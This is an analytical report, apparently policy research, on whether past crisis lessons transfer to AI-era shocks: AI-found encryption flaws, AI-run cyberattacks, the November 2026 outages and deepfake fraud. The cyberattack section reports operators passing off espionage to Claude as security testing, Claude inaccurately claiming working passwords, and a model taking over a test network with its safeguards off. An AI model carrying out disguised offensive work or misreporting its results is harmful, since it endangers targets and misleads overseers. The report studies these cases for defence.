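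A replacement already exists this time as well. NIST has issued standards for post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect these standards. After the July findings, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to new methods (quoted in Willison, 2026). The December findings mainly shorten the timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

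The public statements keep the algorithm names secret, so an organisation with hundreds of systems to convert can't tell from them which ones use the weakened mathematics. The secrecy may also not last. Two companies reached their findings separately, so others may follow, and according to the joint statement, American labs are not the only ones doing research.

Communication was the weakest part of the response. On the day of the joint announcement, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in its own notice, while the three agencies said in their statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*,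 describe a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Agreeing on one message is a standard step in crisis playbooks, so the failure was in carrying it out.

### Attacks run by AI

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic described an operation it had detected that September. It concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The operators passed the work off as legitimate security testing and relied mostly on ordinary, widely available tools. Claude also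 made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, closed the accounts involved, warned the organisations affected and worked with the authorities. These are familiar containment steps, but the involvement of an AI company was new, and it could see the whole campaign rather than just the part aimed at a single victim. Anthropic did less well at sharing signs of the attack. Its public report gave other defenders no technical indicators to search for in their own networks, and several security researchers criticised this omission.

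An AI company can help in this way only if the attackers use its service, and no provider monitors a criminal who runs an open model on his own computer. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributes the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of commercial ones.

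In other respects, the NCSC's assessment strongly supports the view that past lessons transfer. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited was new, and existing best practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The AI tools were noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. In early November, officials had seen a surge in the discovery of flaws but still no corresponding rise in their exploitation, so the rise that followed is too recent to show how defences will cope with sustained pressure.

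On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving beyond simple prompts to teams of autonomous AI agents. Google said it had identified, for the first time, attackers using AI to find weaknesses and launch attacks without human involvement. These systems continuously examine software updates, work out which flaw each update fixes and build an attack that exploits it.

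"No human in the loop" may overstate the change slightly. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's analysts placed the threat at a stage where AI carries out several phases of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Most likely, people still choose to start these campaigns and leave much of the work to the AI. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, added that the attacks use no groundbreaking methods but exploit unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale.

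Speed matters because attackers have always been able to use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Users were safe if they installed the patch before attackers worked out how to exploit the flaw, and in 2017 they had 59 days before WannaCry arrived. Attackers who automate that work can leave users far less time. The NCSC now wants technical teams to patch in hours and expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). However, banking executives and NSA officials told US lawmakers that rushed patches contributed to outages in November, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Trust, but prepare* (2026).

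### Earlier bug-finding tools and the UK network test

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that defenders have been through something like this before, with two older kinds of tool. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it fail. A symbolic execution engine treats the inputs as unknowns in an equation and solves for the values that would make the program run each part of its code. Both have been "superhuman" for years, meaning they find flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them.

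Defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and deeper access to their own systems, and because the security industry paid for much of the tools' development. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that language models are a real improvement but ask why this one should require extraordinary government action when the earlier jump did not.

Firefox and Linux fit the argument well, as does some recent government work. Staff at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using advanced models to search a test version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can monitor and change them, but warns that they will need investment and clear direction to make use of it.

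The comparison is weaker for attacks than for flaws. A fuzzer can find a weak point in a program, but it can't break into a company, move from one computer to the next and adapt when blocked. AI systems have begun to do this. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had spent five months building it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 attempts, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model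 on a much easier network, which was small and weakly defended.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against misuse, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the start. An alert team might well have noticed an intrusion that took 15 hours, especially if the model was as noisy as the tools the NCSC has seen. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor and exploited several previously unknown flaws but failed most of the medium and hard challenges.

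The test had no security team, but many schools, clinics and small utilities, unlike large banks, have nobody watching their networks at night either. For them, the test may be more realistic than its caveats suggest, and their networks are often easier to break into than the one the institute built.

Under this test, the history of fuzzers supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that well-staffed defenders can use a powerful new tool to their advantage, but it gives little reassurance about organisations with no staff to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly share this concern. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and want AI-assisted security testing to reach schools, hospitals and small businesses.

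Private reporting and basic security controls have carried over well to AI. Volume and speed strain the work of checking reports, writing patches and installing them, which takes many people. More money and staff would relieve much of that strain without changing the methods, so the case for transfer is good for most attacks so far.

The case would weaken if attacks routinely began within hours of a patch's release, because many organisations could not install the patch in time, however well they prepared. They would then need defences that act without waiting for a person. Britain has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that would detect and block attacks. But the NCSC's Dave Chismon has warned that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, and that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin 2026,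 *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

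## The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, seven large organisations lost computer systems that millions of people rely on. Email stopped, planes stayed on the ground across the United States, and customers of the country's largest bank could not move their money. Many people suspected an attack, and some suspected AI.

Few of these outages were AI shocks in the strict sense. Incompatible routers could have grounded the planes even in a world without AI. The outages still matter to the claim that past lessons transfer, because its supporters expect most AI shocks to look like software outages. If the playbook for ordinary outages works badly, applying it to AI shocks will not help much.

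### What failed and how it came back

*Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists all of the failures except the one at the NSA, which ABC News reported in *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026).

| Date | Organisation | What stopped | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and other office services in 74 countries and territories | A software defect dating from July |
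| 13 November | Workday, which sells business software | Service to more than 10,000 companies | An unintended link between disaster recovery systems and live databases |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Nearly all US departures | Incompatible routers, according to its contractor |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Final aircraft weights and other data that pilots need | A technology issue |
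| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Logins and transfers for much of the day | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store | An internal update |
| 17 November | NSA | An internal system for sharing classified information | Hurried patches, as officials reportedly told Congress |

Microsoft's email service receives its traffic through gateway servers. A July update introduced a defect into the version of Windows on those servers, and the defect lay dormant for about four months. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, describes three ordinary conditions that together triggered it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat and meeting program had shifted onto the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Under that load, servers stopped responding. The system automatically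 sent their traffic elsewhere, and the safeguards that should have confined the problem to one region failed. More than 80% of the affected gateway servers went down, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026).

The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day. Microsoft then worked through the backlog of email and declared the incident resolved early on 14 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that some messages never arrived. Some of the repairs Microsoft has promised run into 2027.

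The FAA's network problems began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, in the system that carries radio and radar signals between air traffic controllers and distant antennas. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds made the network unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct planes between airports. Investigators identified a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where technicians were installing a router, as possible sources. The FAA disabled more than 60 other routers of the same make as a precaution, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026).

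Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA said the ground stop did not cause all of the cancellations (EconoTimes, *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). Delays and cancellations lasted three days. Reuters' *L3Harris blames router ‘incompatibility’ in US ground stop* (2026) puts the total at more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million passengers.

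Explaining the outage took longer than repairing it. On 30 November, the FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, announced that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch from copper wire to fibre on one circuit had made the problem worse (L3Harris, 2026). The next day, FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House committee that a contractor had accidentally set off the failure while trying to fix a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). HPE, which owns the router maker Juniper, says that its device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. HPE also denies making the router that needs a software change (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*).

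### Attack, coincidence or hurried repairs

A coordinated attack is the explanation with the least evidence. Investigators traced the flood of messages in the FAA's network to the agency's own sites, though it resembled a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a network with traffic. On 18 November, the White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) reported no sign of a coordinated attack, state activity or a malign actor. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said he was 98% certain.

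*Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (Price and Cooper, 2026) describes staunch allies of President Trump rejecting the official denials and accusing his administration of lying or hiding the true cause. The technical findings since then are better evidence than the denials. L3Harris had a strong incentive to blame hackers but admitted that its own network had failed. Microsoft likewise described its own defect and failed safeguards.

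The claim that the outages were unrelated is well supported for Microsoft and the FAA, whose failures had different and fairly well-documented causes. For United, Chase and Apple, the claim rests on much briefer explanations. The outages seem unrelated in the sense that none caused another, but several could still have come from the same pressure.

That pressure may have been the rush to fix flaws found with AI. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces this explanation to a Washington Sun report, in which three anonymous sources said Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately blamed rushed fixes for temporarily overwhelming their systems. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked badly installed patches to the NSA and bank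 outages. The two accounts may not be independent, because the senator's staff could have heard the same briefings.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said publicly that organisations were taking systems offline to patch them, and that some systems did not restart properly when control shifted between connected machines. Neither the White House nor the FAA connected the outages to AI.

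The evidence for this explanation is therefore moderate for the NSA and the banks and weak for the rest. The FAA's contractor was replacing old wiring. Microsoft's defect dated from July, so a rush to patch in November cannot have introduced it, although the July update may have been hurried too. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) has a headline that goes beyond the article's evidence. Even at the banks, AI found the flaws, but people decided how quickly to install the fixes.

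Separate failures can result from the same pressure to patch quickly. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If one fix in every few thousand knocks out an important service, eight times as many fixes would produce about eight times as many outages, and a bad week could contain several that are otherwise unrelated.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that security teams do not always have time to test every update, because attackers can exploit a known flaw while they wait. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. Steinhauer expects the number of fixes to peak and then fall as old software gets cleaner, which would make the problem temporary. VandeHei and Allen report that government officials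 and AI experts expect it to last for months.

### What the CrowdStrike outage had already taught

Companies had a recent and expensive lesson in how updates go wrong. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to the program that watches its customers' Windows computers for intruders. CrowdStrike's investigation found that the update needed 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

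CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that could no longer start were unable to download a correction. Technicians had to visit many of the machines one by one, start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often after typing in a long key to unlock the disk. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers. Parametrix, an insurance company that monitors cloud services, put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

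| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Microsoft, 2026 | FAA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A faulty update that crashed computers at once | A dormant defect and heavy load | Incompatible routers that flooded a network |
| Scale | 8.5 million computers | Users in 74 countries and territories | 17 of 22 control centres |
| Main losses | $5.4 billion at large US companies | Almost a day of email and office services | Up to 12,462 cancelled flights on the day |
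| Recovery | About 97% of installations back within a week | Almost 24 hours, then a backlog | Under five hours, then three days of delays |

The best-known lesson of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage was staged release, which means sending an update to a small group first and widening the group only if nothing breaks. CrowdStrike already did this for new versions of its program but not for small updates like the one that failed, and it promised to stage those too. Staging would very probably have limited the outage to a few thousand machines, because the first ones crashed almost immediately.

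Staging would have helped much less in November 2026. Microsoft's defect had been in service for about four months and appeared only under an unusual load. *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* (iTnews) reports that newer servers were more vulnerable than those in Microsoft's test laboratories. L3Harris was already replacing the FAA's wiring in stages. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the company had finished more than 70% of the planned move to fibre. A small trial group reveals a fault that breaks any single machine, but it can easily miss one that appears only when particular machines interact under heavy traffic. To find such interaction faults, engineers have to test the same equipment that is in service, under realistic load.

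Another lesson was rollback, which means returning to the last version that worked. The computers stranded in 2024 showed that a company also needs a way to undo an update on a machine that will not start. In November 2026, the difficulty was knowing what to undo. Microsoft first blamed an earlier upgrade to its network capacity and only later identified the July defect. The FAA switched off the suspect routers on the day of the outage, without waiting for a diagnosis, and by 17 November it had stopped installing more of them, according to ABC News' *FAA halts router installation following nationwide ground stop* (2026). This was a sensible use of rollback, even if the routers turn out not to have been at fault.

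Planners also advise organisations to have a manual fallback for when computers fail. After the CrowdStrike update, Delta Air Lines lost track of its crews and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. In 2026, air traffic controllers still had some radio and radar feeds and fell back on established safety procedures. United did worse, because pilots need the aircraft's final weight before take-off and whatever manual method the airline had did not keep flights on time.

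Keeping a spare supplier seems to be the lesson that the fewest organisations had adopted. Many of Microsoft's customers buy email, chat, file storage and security tools from it as a bundle, so they lost several at once. Kerravala argues that businesses should plan for the loss of an entire service, not just a server or a data centre. That is expensive, because a company has to pay for a second service it may never need and train people to use it.

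Backup systems can also cause outages. Workday's outage came from a link to its disaster recovery systems. At Microsoft, extra Teams traffic reached the email gateways through a failover, an automatic switch to backup capacity. Clayton described other systems that failed when control passed between connected machines. An organisation that has never switched to its backup under load does not know whether the backup will work.

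The comparison mostly supports the transfer claim, though it also suggests that companies apply old lessons poorly. Engineers already knew how to test under load, contain a failure in one region and keep a second supplier. None of the November outages required a new kind of repair. But staged release, the lesson people most associate with CrowdStrike, would not have been enough to prevent the two largest failures.

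### The ground stop

A ground stop is an FAA order that holds planes at their departure airports. Planes already in the air carry on and land. The FAA routinely issues ground stops for single airports, for example during thunderstorms, but nationwide ones are rare. It ordered a short one in January 2023, after contractors accidentally deleted files while repairing the link between a safety database and its backup. Price and Cooper describe the November 2026 nationwide stop as the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

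The ground stop is a clear example of a pre-authorised power. The FAA could order it without asking Congress for permission, arguing with each airline or knowing what was wrong. According to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the agency acted "out of an abundance of caution". CNN's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026) reports that L3Harris announced its explanation 17 days later, when the FAA had still not independently confirmed it. If the law had required proof of the cause first, planes would have kept taking off while controllers struggled with unreliable radios.

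The FAA's power to ground planes works because a parked plane is safe, pilots and airlines know the procedure from routine use, and the FAA can lift the order as quickly as it imposed it. The losses, mostly of time and money, are large but easy to see.

Some people suspected that a new AI system called SMART had caused the outage, but the FAA ruled it out the same evening, according to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026). If SMART had been sending controllers bad data, holding planes on the ground would still have been the right first step. As the transfer claim predicts, the response to losing reliable air traffic control does not depend on the cause.

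Few other industries can stop so safely. If a bank halts all payments to contain a fault, people cannot buy food or pay wages, and an emergency department cannot ask patients to wait at home until its computers recover. In these industries, a power to switch off an AI system is useful only to the extent that staff can do the work manually.

### When the responders lose the same systems

Outage plans usually assume that responders still have working tools. The objection from shared dependence is that this assumption is becoming less true, because hospitals, banks, governments and the technicians who repair their systems all rely on the same few suppliers. One failure can then both cause the damage and disable the response.

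The Microsoft outage came close to this. It hit email and Teams, which staff use to coordinate, as well as Defender, which detects attacks, and Intune, which administrators use to manage computers remotely. *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) reports concern about whether critical security alerts were getting through, and iTnews reported that phishers were quick to exploit the confusion. Dependence also spread the Chase outage to customers of other banks, who had trouble when they dealt with Chase.

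The objection challenges a central assumption of the case for transfer, that response functions such as communication carry over from one crisis to another. If an outage cuts off communication, even a correct plan may be impossible to follow.

Defenders of the transfer claim can reply that this is an old outage problem. Hurricanes bring down phone masts, so emergency services carry radios. The CrowdStrike update disrupted emergency call centres in several US states. The remedies are also old, and many are cheap: a backup communication channel from a different supplier, a printed list of phone numbers, and an agreement on who takes charge if nobody can reach the usual person.

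The reply is right about the kind of problem, but organisations often do not know what they share, as with the invented hospital and its neighbour. A second email service also does not help if both services run in the same data centre. To find such links, a planner has to ask suppliers about their own suppliers, and many will not want to answer.

The other weak point is timing, because mutual aid works when one organisation is in trouble and its neighbours are not. If thousands of organisations rush to install the same fixes, several can fail in the same week even if they share no supplier, and the experts they would call may already be busy. Spacing out the less urgent fixes would reduce this risk but leave known flaws open for longer.

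AI adds to the dependence when a few companies supply the models that everyone uses. Microsoft's email and its AI assistant, Copilot, went down together. Losing an assistant for a day is usually a nuisance, but engineers who rely on a model to diagnose faults could lose it in the same outage they are trying to repair. A second model from another company would solve most of this problem if it runs on separate systems and someone has tried it beforehand.

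## Fraud with cloned voices, faces and automated messages

Fraud, unlike an outage, is deliberate, and criminals change their methods when a bank blocks them. They now use AI to copy voices and faces and to write persuasive messages in bulk. Banks and police dealt with criminals who adapt long before AI, so fraud is a good test of whether past lessons still work when criminals have new tools.

### The Arup fraud

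In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The South China Morning Post reports that he then joined a video conference with people he took to be the finance chief and other colleagues. Over a week, he transferred HK$200 million (about US$26 million) to five bank accounts in 15 payments. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that everyone else on the call was fake, and that the criminals had used YouTube video and audio of the real people to imitate them.

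The employee was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024). Calling the finance chief at that point would probably have ended the fraud, as long as the employee took the number from the company directory. A number in the message would have led back to the criminals.

The video call removed his doubts. AI mattered most here because it defeated the informal check of recognising a colleague's face and voice. Calling back would still have worked, since the criminals controlled the meeting but not the real finance chief's phone. Dezeen reports that the fraud came to light when the employee raised the matter with headquarters, so a similar check exposed it after the money had gone.

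The transfers averaged more than HK$13 million each. A second approver could have stopped them, but only by checking the request independently. An approver who had sat through the same fake meeting, or who took a colleague's word that the boss had asked, would have added no protection. The limit that triggers a second approval would also have to apply to the total going to new accounts, because criminals can split a payment to stay under it.

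A delay on large transfers to new accounts can prevent a theft if someone uses the time to check the request, but otherwise it only postpones the theft. If Arup's bank had held the first payment for two days and the employee had contacted headquarters in the meantime, the company would have lost nothing.

Arup declined to give details during the police investigation, so it is unclear which of these controls it had. Hong Kong's police had never seen a fake video conference used this way, but none of the three controls depends on spotting a fake. Fixed rules also make checking less awkward, because an employee who must call back about every large payment is not accusing the boss of being an impostor.

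### How banks fight fraud

Private customers have no second person to approve their payments, so banks have to provide similar protection. Their software compares each payment with the customer's habits and with the bank's information about the receiving account. Banks also search for mule accounts, which criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on.

If a payment looks suspicious, the bank can hold it while a specialist talks to the customer. Fraud staff call this "breaking the spell". British branch staff can also call the police, under a scheme described in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. A member of staff raised the alarm, and police arrested two people waiting outside in a van. The scheme prevented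 £58.8 million in losses that year.

Once money has left the victim's account, the sending bank asks the receiving bank to freeze it before it moves on, but this often fails. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), by the consultancy Frontier Economics, found that British payment firms recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund. In Singapore, police froze S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026, equal to about 24% of losses in that period, though the frozen money has not necessarily been returned to victims.

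Reimbursement rules decide who bears the remaining loss, which gives banks a reason to prevent it. Public warnings are the last part of the playbook. UK Finance thinks advertising and on-screen warnings probably explain why losses to criminals posing as police officers or bank staff have fallen to their lowest recorded level.

Most of this works the same way with or without AI, because a bank can hold a payment whatever persuaded the customer to make it. The exceptions are checks in which the bank itself relies on a voice or a face. In a foreword to the same report, the anti-fraud companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin warn that criminals use faked faces to open accounts. Telephone banking losses fell by 53% in 2025, to a record low of £7.9 million, even though cloned voices might be able to defeat banks' voice recognition. UK Finance considers voice recognition still effective, but adds that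 fewer people now bank by phone.

### Refunds in Britain and account restrictions in Singapore

Many victims send the money themselves, so passwords and security codes do not protect them. Victims did this in 80.8% of scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Britain and Singapore have both passed rules for such cases, but they apply at different moments.

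British banks call this authorised push payment fraud, meaning that a criminal deceived the customer into approving the payment. Under a voluntary code, member firms refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while most other firms refunded far less. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Receiving firms had rarely paid anything before, so this gave them a strong new reason to close mule accounts.

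Firms can deduct up to £100 from a refund and can refuse refunds to customers who took too little care, but neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability made it harder to protect themselves. The rules don't cover card payments, transfers abroad or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. The regulator had planned a refund limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. A company like Arup would get no refund, because the rules protect only individuals, very small businesses and small charities.

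Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, lets police order banks to restrict a victim's account. Police have used it for people who still believed the scammer after officers tried to persuade them otherwise. A refund rule does little for these victims, because they will not make a claim and may keep sending money.

| | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 7 October 2024 | 1 July 2025 |
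| Main power or duty | Payment firms must refund victims | Police can have a victim's account restricted |
| When it helps | After the money has gone | Before more money goes |
| Who it covers | Consumers, very small firms and small charities | Victims whom police could not persuade |
| Use so far | £316 million refunded by March 2026 | 18 orders by June 2026 |

The British rules have helped victims. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms refunded 88% of the money in eligible claims over the first 18 months and rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless. There is little sign so far that guaranteed refunds have made people careless, as some had feared. This may be because only 24% of consumers surveyed in January 2025 knew about the rules.

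The rules probably reduced fraud too. Frontier Economics, which the regulator commissioned, estimates that scams sent through Britain's main instant payment system were worth about 21% less in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Payment firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration.

Singapore has used its power too rarely to affect national totals. Police recorded roughly 34,500 scams in the Act's first year, or about 1,900 for each order. Scams had already fallen by 26% in the first half of 2025, before the Act took effect. An order could still save one person's life savings, and the threat of one may help officers persuade others. Rare use also limits the power's main drawback, that it overrides an adult's control of their own money.

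Both measures needed new law, which is more than a modest change to a playbook. But they apply whether or not a criminal used AI, so someone deceived by a cloned voice today can use rules written for ordinary fraud. British regulators had settled the details of their measure in December 2023, a month before the Arup call.

### Official losses and the share attributed to AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. PPC Land reports 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses, so the average AI-related complaint involved roughly twice as much money as the average complaint overall. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

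UK Finance and the Singapore police classify scams by the story the criminal tells, such as a fake investment or a fake police officer, and neither has a category for AI.

| Source | Period | Reported losses | Change on a year earlier | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 2025 | $20.9 billion | Up 26% | 4.3% |
| UK Finance | 2025 | £1.28 billion | Up 4% | No category |
| Singapore police | 2025 | S$913 million | Down 18% | No category |
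| Singapore police | January–June 2026 | S$411 million | Down 18% | No category |

The FBI and British totals are not comparable because the FBI's covers many kinds of online crime, while the British one covers payment fraud reported by financial firms.

The share of fraud that the FBI links to AI depends on whether people mention AI in their complaints. People usually cannot tell whether a machine wrote a well-written email, and they will not notice a good enough fake voice. The FBI warns that its count may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The true figure is probably higher, but some victims may blame AI for an ordinary impostor, or mention it only because the fake investment was in an AI company. One year of data is also too little to show a trend.

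Changes in total losses are equally hard to interpret. UK Finance reports that losses from authorised fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, at a time when Frontier Economics says the refund rules were reducing this fraud. Both can be right, because UK Finance counts a scam in the year the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim paid. If a victim put money into a fake fund in June 2024, before the refund rules existed, and discovered the fraud in November 2025, the loss could appear in the 2025 total.

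Such delays are common. One set of cases suggests that victims take about 18 months on average to report an investment scam. To keep its comparison consistent, Frontier Economics included only losses reported within six months, so its estimate shows little about the scams that take longest to report, which often involve large losses.

Even if the fall is real, the refund rules may not have caused it. They applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare against. The best evidence that they helped is that the firms with the most to lose improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52–94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. One firm told the evaluators that the refund requirement was "the main driver behind the investment" it made in fraud controls. But the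 worst performers also had the most room to improve, and unusually bad figures tend to move back towards the average anyway. The rules probably caused part of the fall, but it isn't known how much.

A few large cases can also distort a small country's total. Singapore's losses fell by S$199 million in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. But four cases had accounted for S$237.9 million of the previous year's losses, according to the force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). Without those four, losses would have risen slightly. The fall in the first half of 2026 is more convincing because the number of scams, the median loss and the number of losses above S$100,000 also fell.

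### Whether fraudsters adapt faster than defences

Critics of the transfer claim can object that criminals learn from every successful defence what to avoid, and that AI lets them try alternatives faster. The figures show plenty of adaptation. British banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the receiving account, which helps when a criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, but not when the victim intends to pay the criminal, for example for a fake investment. Losses from scams where the victim intends to pay the criminal rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million, and all four types of scam in that group reached record levels.

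Criminals also moved to payments that the rules do not cover. British losses on authorised payments sent abroad rose by 40% in 2025, to £69.6 million. In Singapore, scams by people posing as government officials more than doubled in 2025 while the total number of scams fell, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). Scammers there increasingly ask victims to hand over cash, gold or luxury watches, which a bank cannot recall.

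Supporters of the claim reply that fraud controls were designed for opponents who adapt. If they are right, criminals should keep switching methods without total losses rising sharply. This fits Britain, where total losses have stayed between £1.17 billion and £1.31 billion every year since 2020, while AI tools became cheap and widely available. Card fraud as a share of spending was about a third lower in 2025 than in 2016.

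The refund rules also prevented more fraud than they visibly pushed elsewhere. Frontier Economics found that consumers' losses on payments abroad rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, compared with the £73 million fall in domestic scams. Even if the rules caused all of that rise, it would cancel only about half of the gain. Scams involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million. But they were already rising before the rules, and the estimate of domestic scams includes many of them.

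The financial case for the rules is weaker. The consultancy estimates a net effect between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year, after counting firms' costs, the possible shift abroad and an allowance for scams that victims have not yet reported. It thinks the true figure is higher, because fraud would probably have grown without the rules.

The evidence on the kind of fraud that hit Arup is mixed. British losses to fake chief executives and false invoices fell from £55 million in 2024 to £46.9 million in 2025. In Singapore, losses to equivalent scams, in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers, nearly tripled to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026. The Singapore Police Force lists digital manipulation as one of several methods but does not say how often criminals used it. The British decline suggests that AI has not made this fraud unstoppable, but the rise in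 Singapore is a reminder that companies may know the right controls and still not use them.

The 26% rise in the FBI's figures is harder to reconcile with the supporters' reply. Better reporting may explain some of it, but a rise that large gives no reason to think American defences are keeping up.

The number of scam attempts is a further concern. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, recorded 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025. Losses to authorised fraud rose much less, so the defences stopped much of the increase. But a specialist can talk to only so many customers in a day, and if AI multiplied the attempts tenfold, banks would need far more staff or would have to hold many more payments automatically. That has not happened yet. Payment firms reported anecdotally in June 2026 that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but had not changed fundamentally,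 according to Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026).

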